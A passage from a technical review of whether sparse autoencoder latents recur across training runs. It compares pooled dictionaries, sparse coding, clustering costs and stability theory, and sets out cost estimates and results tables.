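Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the pooled dictionary with a standard TopK SAE on four tests from SAEBench, a collection of SAE evaluations. Higher scores are better on all four.

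| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its explanation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Correcting a biased classifier by removing 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation with 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. Gadgil and colleagues repeated targeted probe perturbation five times for single SAEs, and the 95% confidence intervals were ±0.015 on Pythia-160M and ±0.016 on Gemma. The comparison is rough because those are different models, but a drop of 0.017 is not much larger than these intervals. The improvement in explanations is more convincing, since the corresponding intervals were only ±0.003 and ±0.006. It also fits another result from GPT-2, where perfect explanation scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable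 latents as among unstable ones, so selecting for recurrence should raise the average explanation score.

Tuning undoes part of the selection. In the example with the cut-off near 0.3, some latents had a lower reappearance probability after tuning than any had before it. This happened after only about 240 steps, if tuning used the same batch size as the original training, compared with 122,000 steps for each source run. The final dictionary is therefore different from the one selected for recurrence across runs, and its recurrence has to be measured again.

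The pooled dictionary still compares well with some other ways of making SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the training loss to give more weight to errors in low-variance directions. This could reduce the share of unstable latents, but it made reconstruction substantially worse. Pooling largely avoided that trade-off, although it requires training several SAEs first.

### Why an encoder is hard to refit

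Consensus NMF holds its programs fixed while refitting the usages, but Gerasimov and colleagues continue training, which also changes the decoder vectors. They do not say how they initialize the encoder, and no choice is obviously correct, because an encoder row depends on the whole dictionary it was trained with.

A small example shows the problem. Run A has the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and run B has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both contain (1, 0), but the encoder rows that give the correct codes for it are different:

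run A: (1, −1.33)  run B: (1, 0)

The negative number in run A's row subtracts the part of the input that the other latent, (0.8, 0.6), accounts for. In run B the other latent is perpendicular, so there is nothing to subtract.

Suppose that a merged dictionary takes (1, 0) and its encoder row from run B, and (0.8, 0.6) and its encoder row from run A. The input (1.8, 0.6) is the sum of the two decoder vectors, so both codes should be 1. But the row from run B gives 1.8 for the first code, so the reconstruction is (2.6, 0.6). Averaging the two runs' rows for (1, 0) gives (1, −0.67), which produces a code of 1.4 and a reconstruction of (2.2, 0.6), which is still wrong. A nonnegative least-squares refit gives the correct codes because it uses only the decoder vectors and the input.

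This difficulty is worse for an averaged decoder vector, because no run trained an encoder row for it. The encoder rows of the matching latents may not be similar either. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* found that 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% also passed a stricter test that required the encoder rows to match. Merging latents by their decoder vectors alone, as the pooled dictionary does, could therefore combine latents that respond to different inputs.

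The closest SAE equivalent of the refit would be to train a new encoder while keeping the consensus vectors fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried something similar, but only on their synthetic data, and it did not improve explained variance. Nelson and colleagues give a general reason to expect difficulties, which is that finding a good sparse code is a hard optimization problem, while an SAE's encoder applies only one matrix and a simple sparsity rule. In earlier work they cite, learning to predict such codes required a specialized recurrent network, even though the dictionary was known and the network could train on correct examples.

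### Sparse coding instead of an encoder

The alternative is to do without an encoder and solve for the codes of each input separately. This is called sparse coding, and it is the direct counterpart of the NMF refit. With the decoder vectors d₁, …, d_m and the offset b held fixed, it finds the codes a₁, …, a_m that

minimize ½ ‖x − b − (a₁d₁ + … + a_m d_m)‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_m), with every a zero or positive

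The first term is the same squared error as in consensus NMF. The second, the λ penalty, favours codes with few active vectors. It is needed because an SAE dictionary has far more vectors than dimensions. With 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, least squares alone could usually reconstruct an activation in many different ways, using hundreds of vectors at a time.

The penalty also makes the remaining codes too small. If the only decoder vector is (1, 0), the offset is zero, the input is (3, 0) and λ is 0.5, sparse coding gives a code of 2.5 rather than 3. ConSDL, a method that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026, corrects this by keeping the active vectors that sparse coding chose and refitting their codes without the penalty, which gives 3 in this example.

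Choi and colleagues tested the value of sparse coding on synthetic data with a known dictionary. They trained ordinary SAEs, froze the decoders, and replaced the encoder's codes with codes optimized for each data point. The table gives the results when all true features were equally common, and its last two columns show the average correlation between the resulting codes and the true ones.

| SAE type and size | Average cosine of decoder vectors to the truth | Codes from the encoder | Codes from sparse coding |
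|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 latents | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU, 6,144 latents | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU, 9,216 latents | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU, 12,288 latents | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK, 3,072 latents | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK, 6,144 latents | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK, 9,216 latents | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The encoder caused most of the remaining error when the dictionary was nearly correct, and sparse coding removed much of it. Better codes hardly helped if the dictionary was poor. This is encouraging for a consensus procedure, provided that combining the runs produces accurate decoder vectors. Choi and colleagues did not try sparse coding on a dictionary built from several runs.

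ConSDL instead uses sparse coding to make individual runs agree with each other. It alternates between computing the codes for a batch of inputs and improving the dictionary with those codes fixed. It also penalizes vectors that are active on the same input and point in nearly the same direction, because training otherwise produces many duplicates.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three runs of each. They paired each latent in one run with a latent in another, one to one, by their decoder vectors. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between the paired decoder vectors, and code agreement is the average correlation between the paired latents' codes.

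| Method | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE (adds latents one at a time) | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| iSAE (the variant by Nelson and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |

ConSDL's dictionary agreement is 17.6% above the average of the other six methods, and its code agreement is 35.9% above. The gains over the best competitor on each measure across all four models are smaller, at 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for codes, so the main improvement is in the codes. On the vision model CLIP, about 9,000 of 12,288 latents recurred with an average cosine above 0.7 for ConSDL, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

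MP-SAE learns similar dictionaries across runs, but its codes differ. Duplicates may explain part of this gap, since about a quarter of its latents were inactive or near copies of others. A latent with several near copies is easy to match in another run, which raises dictionary agreement. But two runs may activate different copies on the same input, which lowers code agreement. Choi and colleagues saw duplicates raise dictionary agreement when they trained ConSDL without its penalty for similar vectors. Agreement on CLIP was 0.85, but it fell to 0.78 after they removed the duplicates.

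The refit was essential. On Pythia-160M, sparse coding alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents unused and gave a dictionary agreement of 0.29. Adding the refit, with λ adjusted to keep a similar number of latents active, brought every latent into use and raised agreement to 0.84.

Solving an optimization problem for every token is slow. In the same model and at the same size, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and about 22 times as long to compute the codes for a new token. A researcher who already has a consensus dictionary would only need to compute codes, and only for the text they want to analyse.

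Penalizing large weights during training can make single runs agree more, and it takes less compute than combining many runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* did this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that survived training, the share with both a matching decoder vector and a matching encoder row rose from below 2% to about 35%. But in one pair of SAEs, 16,384 latents survived without the penalty and only 1,699 with it. At those sizes, the number of shared latents would rise from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a far smaller gain than the percentages suggest.

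### Testing the result on new runs

A consensus dictionary should itself be reproducible. The direct test is to divide the runs into two separate sets, build a dictionary from each, and compare them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs in their main setting, enough for two sets of 48, but they built each pool from the first runs of a single sequence and did not compare dictionaries from separate sets. Choi and colleagues compare single runs, so their results do not show whether a consensus dictionary is reproducible either.

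The test matters because choosing latents and scoring them on the same runs overstates how often they recur. If 1,000 latents each have a true reappearance probability of 0.5 and there are four source runs, about 125 of them will match in all three other runs by chance, and the procedure will select them as perfectly recurrent. In new runs, they would reappear only about half the time. This error is small with 96 runs because the estimates are much more precise, but much of the appeal of pooling is that a few runs seem to be enough.

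Building a dictionary from each of two separate sets of runs would also reveal problems that precise estimates cannot remove. Each set has a different first run, so the two dictionaries would differ wherever the pooling depends on order. Latents near the cut-off would often enter only one dictionary, because with 48 runs an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.07. Tuning could then make the two dictionaries differ more.

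The closest existing result comes from Gadgil and colleagues, who built five dictionaries by joining eight SAEs in each, all trained from different starting weights. For every latent, they found the highest cosine similarity to any latent in the other four dictionaries, then averaged these similarities.

| Model | Single SAEs | Eight SAEs joined | One SAE with eight times the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
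| GELU-1L (a one-layer language model) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Joining SAEs leaves every latent unchanged but increases the number of SAEs searched for each latent's best match from four to 32. That alone would raise the average, so the rise from the first column to the second, which Gadgil and colleagues count as improved stability, does not show that the latents are more reproducible.

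A fair comparison would hold the number of candidates constant. It could compare two pooled dictionaries of 16,384 latents each with two ordinary SAEs of the same size that had received the same extra training, using one-to-one matching and comparing codes as well as decoder vectors. A version that averages matching latents would also be worth including, because without averaging, even a perfect selection would leave matched vectors no closer than they are in two single runs. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, two averages of ten copies would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for single copies. That would exceed the decoder threshold of 0.96 that best predicted interchangeable latents in Li's ablation experiments, although the codes would also have to agree.

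## What the procedure costs at the size of a sparse autoencoder

Building a second consensus dictionary from separate runs doubles the number of SAEs to train. In gene-expression ICA, a repeat like that takes very little time. Sastry, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *iModulonMiner and PyModulon*, timed 100 runs with 200 components each on 1,035 samples from the bacterium *E. coli*. The runs took 8 minutes on 64 processor threads, or about 5 seconds each, and comparing and clustering all 20,000 components took another 1.1 minutes. With runs this short, *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules* could use 256 of them. McConn and colleagues did 100 runs at each of 163 different numbers of components, or more than 16,000 runs on one data set.

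For SAEs, comparing components is still cheap, but clustering them is harder and training is far more expensive.

### Comparing and clustering

ICASSO's brain recording gave 15 × 20 = 300 components, or 44,850 pairs, whose similarities take up about 180 kilobytes at four bytes each. Himberg and Hyvärinen describe hierarchical clustering as a method for "a modest number of objects", and stabilized-ica still applies it to the correlations between all pairs.

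The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 have 96 × 16,384 = 1,572,864 latents between them, and the number of pairs is

1,572,864 × 1,572,863 / 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹²

Storing a similarity for each pair would take about 5 terabytes, a thousand times as much as the decoder vectors themselves (4.8 gigabytes).

Computing the similarities is much easier than storing them all. The cosine between two 768-dimensional unit vectors takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions, so all pairs together take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a cautious assumption for a current data-centre GPU, would finish in about 20 seconds. Comparing two runs at a time needs only a gigabyte of memory, and only the matches have to be kept.

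Estimating reappearance probabilities takes even less compute, because it only compares one anchor run with the other 95. This requires 2.5 × 10¹⁰ cosines, which take less than a second on the same processor. Gerasimov and colleagues could therefore easily repeat the estimate with five different anchors.

These figures assume nearest-neighbour matching. If the Hungarian algorithm takes three hours to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents, in line with Song and colleagues' experience, it would take about 3 minutes for two dictionaries of 16,384, because its running time is cubic in the number of latents. Matching all 4,560 pairs of the 96 runs would then take about nine days. The two methods find nearly the same matches, so there is little reason to use the Hungarian algorithm.

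Comparing codes is also feasible because they are sparse. With 64 active latents per token, two runs have only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of latents that fire together on any one token. Most of the compute goes into producing the codes, which takes about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per run for a million tokens. For 96 runs, the total is roughly the same as for computing all the decoder cosines.

Clustering is where the trouble starts. Average linkage, as usually implemented, keeps the whole table of similarities in memory and updates it after every merge. Few computers can hold 5 terabytes, and spreading the table over many machines is awkward because the merges depend on one another. Suppose latents a, b, c and d have these similarities, with all the others lower:

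a–b: 0.90  b–c: 0.91  c–d: 0.92  b–d: 0.80

Latent b is closest to c, but c merges with d first. The average similarity of b to the cluster {c, d} is (0.91 + 0.80)/2 ≈ 0.86, so b merges with a instead. A machine that held only a, b and c would have merged b with c.

*It's Hard to HAC with Average Linkage!* (Bateni, Hershkowitz and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical evidence that this dependence is hard to avoid. Under standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are, exact average linkage cannot be split efficiently among many processors, even when the links between objects form a very simple tree. The paper also shows that for n objects with only a few links each, the running time probably has to grow at least as fast as about n¹·⁵. For 1.57 million latents, this lower bound is only about 2 × 10⁹ steps, which is manageable. The difficulty here comes from the full table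 and from more than a million merges that must be done in order.

### Training

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training a network at six operations per parameter per token, two for computing the output and four for the corrections to the weights. An SAE with 16,384 latents on 768-dimensional activations has 2 × 16,384 × 768 ≈ 25 million parameters, ignoring the offsets. For the billion tokens that Gerasimov and colleagues used, this gives

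6 × 25 million × 1 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

One run therefore costs about 80 times as much as comparing every pair of latents from all 96.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Such an SAE has about 1.07 billion parameters. One training run on 8 billion tokens, the number they used for Pythia, would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 340 times as many as a run for the GPT-2 SAE.

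| | GPT-2, 96 runs | Llama 3 8B, 10 runs | Llama 3 8B, 96 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in all runs | 1.6 million | 1.3 million | 12.6 million |
| Memory for all similarities | 5 TB | 3.4 TB | 317 TB |
| Operations to compare all pairs | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations to train all runs | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Training time at 10¹⁴ operations per second | 40 hours | 60 days | 19 months |

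The training figures are rough estimates that assume the software computes every latent in full at every step. Skipping the inactive latents of a TopK SAE could reduce the compute several-fold, but training would still take far more compute than comparing.

They also leave out the compute needed to produce the activations. Running Llama 3 8B on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, more than twice as much as training one SAE on the resulting activations. Storing one layer's activations would take about 66 terabytes at two bytes per number. Training several SAEs side by side while the language model runs once uses fewer resources, and is possible when all runs see the same data in the same order. Each SAE could still skip or repeat activations at random as they arrive, which would approximate ICASSO's bootstrap test of statistical reliability with little extra compute.

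### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on whether the researcher wants to measure how often one latent recurs or to select a good set of latents. If a latent has reappearance probability p, an estimate from N comparison runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

| Reappearance probability | 10 comparison runs | 95 comparison runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
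| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With 10 comparison runs, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Showing that a latent nearly always recurs takes many runs. To claim with 95% confidence that it recurs in more than 95% of runs, a researcher needs at least 59 comparison runs, even if the latent matches in every one. A latent that recurs in exactly 95% of runs would match in all of 58 runs with probability 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051, and in all of 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. With only 10 runs, all of them matches, the researcher can claim with the same confidence only that the rate is above 74%.

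With 95 comparison runs, a latent can fail to match once and still support the same claim, that its true match rate is above 95%. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it matches in at least 91 runs, so their label is only an estimate. A latent with a true rate of 90% would get the label about 3% of the time. Their layer-by-layer comparison of GPT-2 used 21 SAEs per layer, which gives 20 comparisons and makes the label less precise. A latent then needs 19 matches, and one with a true rate of 85% would get at least that many about 18% of the time.

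It is just as hard to show that a latent is absent from other runs. In the nine Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in the other eight. If a latent is missing from eight other runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of appearing in a run is below about 31%. Many of these latents might therefore appear in further runs, but probably not all of them, because the share without a counterpart fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, along a curve that levelled off above zero.

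Selection needs far fewer runs because most latents in the GPT-2 setting recur either very often or hardly ever, and four runs are enough to separate these two groups. More runs mainly help with the latents in between. For example, if a researcher has 10 comparison runs and keeps every latent that matches in at least five, a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.3 still passes 15% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues built pools from 4, 10 and 96 source runs, and even the 4-run pool yielded a dictionary made up mostly of latents with high reappearance probabilities.

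A researcher could therefore build two pools of five runs each and compare them. On the assumptions above, the 10 runs would take about 4 hours of GPU time for the GPT-2 SAEs and two months for the Llama SAEs. Certifying individual Llama latents at the 95% level would take 60 runs, including the anchor, and about a year of GPU time. Testing only the few latents that matter would not shorten this, since every new comparison requires training a whole SAE. Predicting stability from a single run would avoid the repeated training, but with less certainty.

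### Cheaper ways to cluster

Most of the 5-terabyte table is unnecessary, because a consensus procedure only needs the pairs similar enough to match. With an average reappearance probability of 0.75, a latent would have about 71 matches on average among the other 95 runs. That makes roughly 56 million matching pairs in all, or one pair in 22,000, and a list of these pairs would fit into a gigabyte.

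Average linkage can work from such a list. *TeraHAC* (Dhulipala, Łącki and colleagues, 2023) clustered 31 billion web queries joined by 8 trillion links. Its algorithm may merge two clusters that are slightly less similar than the best available pair. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, it could merge a pair with similarity 0.90 when another pair has 0.99. On smaller data sets with known groups, its quality differed from that of exact clustering by 1% to 3%. *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) built the list of links with an approximate nearest-neighbour search and still matched the quality of a standard exact program.

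Clustering from a list can underestimate the average similarity between clusters, because these algorithms treat every missing link as a similarity of zero. Suppose a and b have merged, and c has a similarity of 0.77 to b and 0.65 to a. The true average is 0.71, so c should join the cluster at a threshold of 0.7. If the list contains only similarities above 0.7, the computed average drops to 0.77/2 ≈ 0.39, and c stays out. Keeping links down to 0.5 would reduce this error but lengthen the list.

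If decoder cosines keep their sign, the software can also save memory without approximation. The average cosine between the members of two clusters equals the dot product of the clusters' mean vectors. For example, if one cluster contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the other only (0, 1), the two cosines are 0 and 0.6. The first cluster's mean is (0.9, 0.3), and its dot product with (0, 1) is 0.3, the average of the two cosines. The software would therefore store one vector per cluster instead of the table, and search for nearest clusters as needed. A few searches per merge add up to about 10¹⁶ operations, less than a tenth of the compute needed to train one GPT-2 SAE, although many searches must wait for earlier merges. The method does not work for absolute cosines, so it suits standard SAEs better than ICA.

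Approximate nearest-neighbour search can also speed up the matching. It sorts vectors into regions and searches only the most promising ones, so it sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour, which is a serious drawback when estimating recurrence. If the search finds 95% of the matches, a latent that recurs in every run has about an even chance of being matched in at least 91 of 95 runs. Exact comparison takes so little compute compared with training that this risk is rarely worth taking.

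Density-based clustering needs only the pairs of components within a fixed distance of each other. In *robustica*, Anglada-Girotto, Miravet-Verde and colleagues (2022) compared six clustering algorithms on 43 gene-expression data sets, with 100 ICA runs of 100 components each. DBSCAN, which OptICA also uses, offered the best balance of speed and quality. It took a median of 2.26 seconds and about 15 gigabytes of memory, and its clusters had a median silhouette of 0.95. The silhouette is high partly because DBSCAN leaves out ambiguous components as noise, whereas algorithms with a fixed number of clusters have to assign every component to a cluster.

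Memory is the problem for SAEs. The GPT-2 pool is 157 times as large as the 10,000 components in this test. If time and memory grow with the square of the number of components, clustering the pool would take 16 hours and about 370 terabytes of memory. DBSCAN, too, would therefore have to work from a list of close pairs.

The other improvements in robustica help SAEs less. Anglada-Girotto and colleagues give matching components the same sign before clustering, which lets them use ordinary distances instead of correlations. In 530 brain tumours, this raised the number of robust components from 63 to 94, though the additional ones tended to form looser clusters. A standard SAE doesn't need this step because its latents already have a fixed sign. The package also compresses the components with PCA. This helps a lot when each component has thousands of gene weights, but the stable latents of the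 GPT-2 SAEs spread over about 620 of 768 dimensions, so PCA can't compress them much.

DBSCAN also joins neighbouring dense regions into one cluster, even if the cluster's two ends are far apart, and this weakness matters more for SAEs than for ICA. If many runs contained latents near each of the vectors at 0°, 40° and 80° from the pooling example, a cosine threshold of 0.7 would chain all three groups into one cluster. A threshold of 0.9 would keep them apart, but it would also lose latents whose copies vary more from run to run. DBSCAN's minimum cluster size also counts latents, not runs. A family of similar latents from a few runs could reach the minimum without any of them recurring often, so a researcher would have to count the runs in each cluster.

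*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* tested how readily families form clusters within single dictionaries. It applied HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts to regions of different density, to the decoder vectors of published SAEs. The algorithm labelled more than 90% of the latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B as noise, and in the best layer of GPT-2 it could cluster only about 35%. The clusters it found were often easy to interpret. One contained 17 latents for compass directions, including four for "north" and five for "west".

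In a pool of many runs, the noise share should be much lower, because each recurrent latent would have dozens of close copies. But a consensus procedure needs to separate the copies of a "north" latent from those of a "west" latent, and an algorithm that groups all compass directions within a single dictionary may well combine them in a pool. Greedy pooling compares each latent directly with the vectors already kept, which avoids linking different latents through chains of similar ones, but its result depends on the order of the runs. Even with 100,000 vectors in the pool, processing all 96 GPT-2 runs would take only about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the pool would take up a few hundred megabytes.

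## What it means when a latent does recur

If a latent has a match in every other run, it is tempting to conclude that it is really there. That can mean at least three things:

- The training objective has a well-determined best solution, and the latent is part of it.
- The latent reflects structure in the network's activations, and the SAE's training would not have produced it anyway.
- The network uses the latent's direction, so later layers would compute something different without it.

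If a latent recurs across independent runs, that is fairly direct evidence that the solution is well determined. Showing that the latent reflects structure in the data, or that it is useful, requires other evidence. Clustering researchers faced the same problem twenty years ago, when they asked whether a clustering that recurs is also correct.

### Stable clusters that are wrong

Analysts often choose the number of clusters by clustering several samples and keeping the number that gives the most similar results. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) illustrates this with four groups of points. The algorithm gives the same result every time only when it looks for four clusters. With two, it sometimes separates top from bottom and sometimes left from right. With five, it has to split one of the four groups, and which one it splits depends on the sample.

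The illustration depends on symmetry, as Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, point out. They draw two samples, cluster each, and measure the probability that two random points share a cluster in one result but not in the other. An algorithm is stable if the expected value of this distance shrinks to zero as the samples grow. They prove that it is stable under three conditions:

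1. On every sample, the algorithm finds the clustering with the lowest cost.
2. With enough data, that clustering also has nearly the lowest possible cost on the whole population.
3. The population has only one best clustering, and any clustering with nearly the lowest cost is nearly identical to it.

The proof shows that, with enough data, the clusterings of both samples nearly minimize the objective, so both are close to the single best clustering and therefore to each other. It does not assume that the best clustering has the right number of clusters.

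They also prove that an algorithm is unstable if a symmetry of the data turns each best clustering into a different one, and conjecture that having several best clusterings always causes instability. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed, in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, that the number of optimal solutions fully determines whether k-means is stable.

In one of the 2006 examples, the data form two clear clusters, spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, but k-means is run with three clusters and so has to split one of the intervals. Points in the unsplit interval have an average squared distance of 4²/12 = 1.33 from their centre. In the interval split into halves, each with its own centre, the average is 2²/12 = 0.33. The total squared distance depends on how much of the data each interval holds.

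| Data in left and right interval | Cost of splitting the left | Cost of splitting the right | Result with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.833 | 0.833 | Varies with the sample |
| 49% and 51% | 0.843 | 0.823 | Always splits the right |

Moving 1% of the data makes the wrong number of clusters stable. With the 49% split, k-means would split the left interval in about 45% of samples of 100 points, about 10% of samples of 10,000, and almost no samples of 100,000. So an analyst who collected more data would become more confident in a third cluster that does not exist. In Ben-David and colleagues' most extreme case, the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have no clusters, yet k-means is stable for any number of clusters.

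The argument applies beyond clusters. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on SAEs trained on part of the data has much the same form, with dictionaries in place of clusterings. An SAE can also have a single best dictionary that is wrong in the same sense. Suppose a network adds a unit vector d₁ to its activations for every French text, and a perpendicular unit vector d₂ as well if that text is a poem, so d₂ never appears without d₁. An SAE with two latents could reconstruct these activations exactly with either of two dictionaries.

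| Dictionary | Codes for prose | Codes for a poem | Summed size of the codes for a poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty favours the second dictionary, so every well-trained run would contain a latent for French poems and none for what the network adds to them. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether later layers read d₂ separately, which more runs would not reveal.

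The first condition of the theorem rarely holds in practice, because k-means and SAE training both often stop at suboptimal solutions. Runs can then reach different solutions even when the optimum is well determined, or reach the same solution because training reliably ends at the same inferior one. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) argue that with finite samples, and without strong assumptions about the data, nothing guarantees that measured stability is close to true stability.

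Von Luxburg advises analysts not to consider completely unstable solutions, but says they need not prefer the most stable of several stable ones. She also notes that instability tends to rise with the number of clusters fitted, even in data that have none. Some methods correct for this by comparing the instability with that found on data without cluster structure, made for instance by shuffling each coordinate separately. In her experience the correction often made no difference, though she had not studied it thoroughly. A comparison of this kind does make a large difference for SAEs.

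### The same network with random weights

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and SAE settings as before. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds.

Automatic explanation scores did not reveal the difference. To score a latent, a language model reads 15 passages, most of them chosen because the latent fires strongly there, and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict whether the latent fires in 14 other passages, and the score is the share it gets right. Latents in the random network can score high because the network still turns different words into different activations. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

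The control is good evidence that recurrence depends on what the network learned. If the SAE's architecture or the statistics of English text were enough to make latents recur, they should have recurred in the random network too.

The collapse in recurrence on a random network is weaker evidence about any particular latent. A random network's activations may have no sparse description that is clearly better than the others, in which case runs would disagree for the same reason that ICA runs disagree on a round Gaussian cloud. The collapse would then show that trained activations have a better-determined solution, but the French poems show that such a solution can still differ from the network's own parts. Any latents that do recur in the random network would be worth examining, because learning cannot explain them, and similar latents in the trained network may also come from the text or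 the architecture.

### Agreement and recovery in synthetic data

In synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether recurrent latents are correct. Across the 16 synthetic settings of Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, and at 0.99 for the codes. The activations had 768 dimensions, and the true dictionaries held 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, with about 60 active at a time.

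Geometry guarantees part of this relationship. If two latents from different runs each have a cosine similarity of c to the same true atom, their similarity to each other is at least

2c² − 1

With c = 0.98, the lower bound is 0.92. Runs that recover the truth almost perfectly must therefore agree, so results that include both near-perfect and failed recovery will tend to show a positive correlation. Agreement does not guarantee recovery, however, since two runs can agree perfectly on a wrong vector. A correlation of 0.90 means that this happened too rarely in these settings to undermine the relationship.

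This was unlikely to happen in the synthetic data, because Choi and colleagues drew the atoms in random directions and chose the active ones independently. No atom appeared only alongside another, as d₂ does in the French example. Real features often depend on one another, and the correlation might be lower if the synthetic ones did too.

Agreement can also be high when the dictionary is poor. Without its refit or its penalty for similar vectors, ConSDL still reached a dictionary agreement of 0.84 on CLIP, although 9,270 of the 12,288 latents were near copies of others. Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not establish recovery. They recommend it as a complementary measure for real activations, where nobody knows the true dictionary. Their results support comparing codes as well as decoder vectors, since the correlation with the truth was higher for codes.

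### Runs that start from the same point

Ben-David and colleagues note that an algorithm is perfectly stable if it returns the same clustering for any data. An SAE's latents depend on its data, but runs can agree partly because they started out the same.

This is the main objection to archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and Prince (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed to make dictionaries more stable. An archetypal SAE ties its decoder vectors to the data:

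D = WC

Here, unlike earlier, each row of D is a decoder vector. The rows of C are fixed reference points, usually the k-means centres of the activations. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every decoder vector is a weighted average of reference points. A relaxed version allows each vector to move a limited distance from this average. Fel and colleagues tested the method on large vision models and reported significantly more stable dictionaries.

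*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the stability to the starting point. Each decoder vector is initialised exactly at one of the k-means centres, which are the same in every run. Two archetypal runs therefore begin with identical dictionaries and differ only in the encoder's initial weights and the order of the data. The standard SAEs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries.

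Brzozowski and Chung also started standard TopK SAEs from the k-means centres, to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. They used DINOv2 activations for rabbit images from Fel and colleagues' published example code, and activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160M. They measured the distance between two runs as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of decoder vectors after one-to-one matching.

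| SAE and starting dictionary | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia, distance | Pythia, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Standard, shared | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The standard SAEs with a shared start agreed most, so the constraint was not needed for stability. It also made reconstruction worse, especially on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues, working with text, also could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct activations competitively. Brzozowski and Chung also test an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off, but this is just a standard SAE with a shared start, so the results are identical by construction and add no evidence.

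The distances in the table mean different things depending on how the runs were initialized. Runs with random starts began far apart and training reduced the distance between them to 0.200, while runs with a shared start began at the same point and training moved them 0.112 apart. Brzozowski and Chung call the movement of independent runs towards each other stabilization, and argue that only this is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

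In one test, archetypal SAEs had different random starts but the same reference points. On Pythia, the distance to the nearest vector in the other run fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while standard SAEs reached about 0.17 after the same amount of training. The archetypal constraint seems to have slowed stabilization, at least at first, but 50 million tokens is a short training run, and longer training might reverse the ranking.

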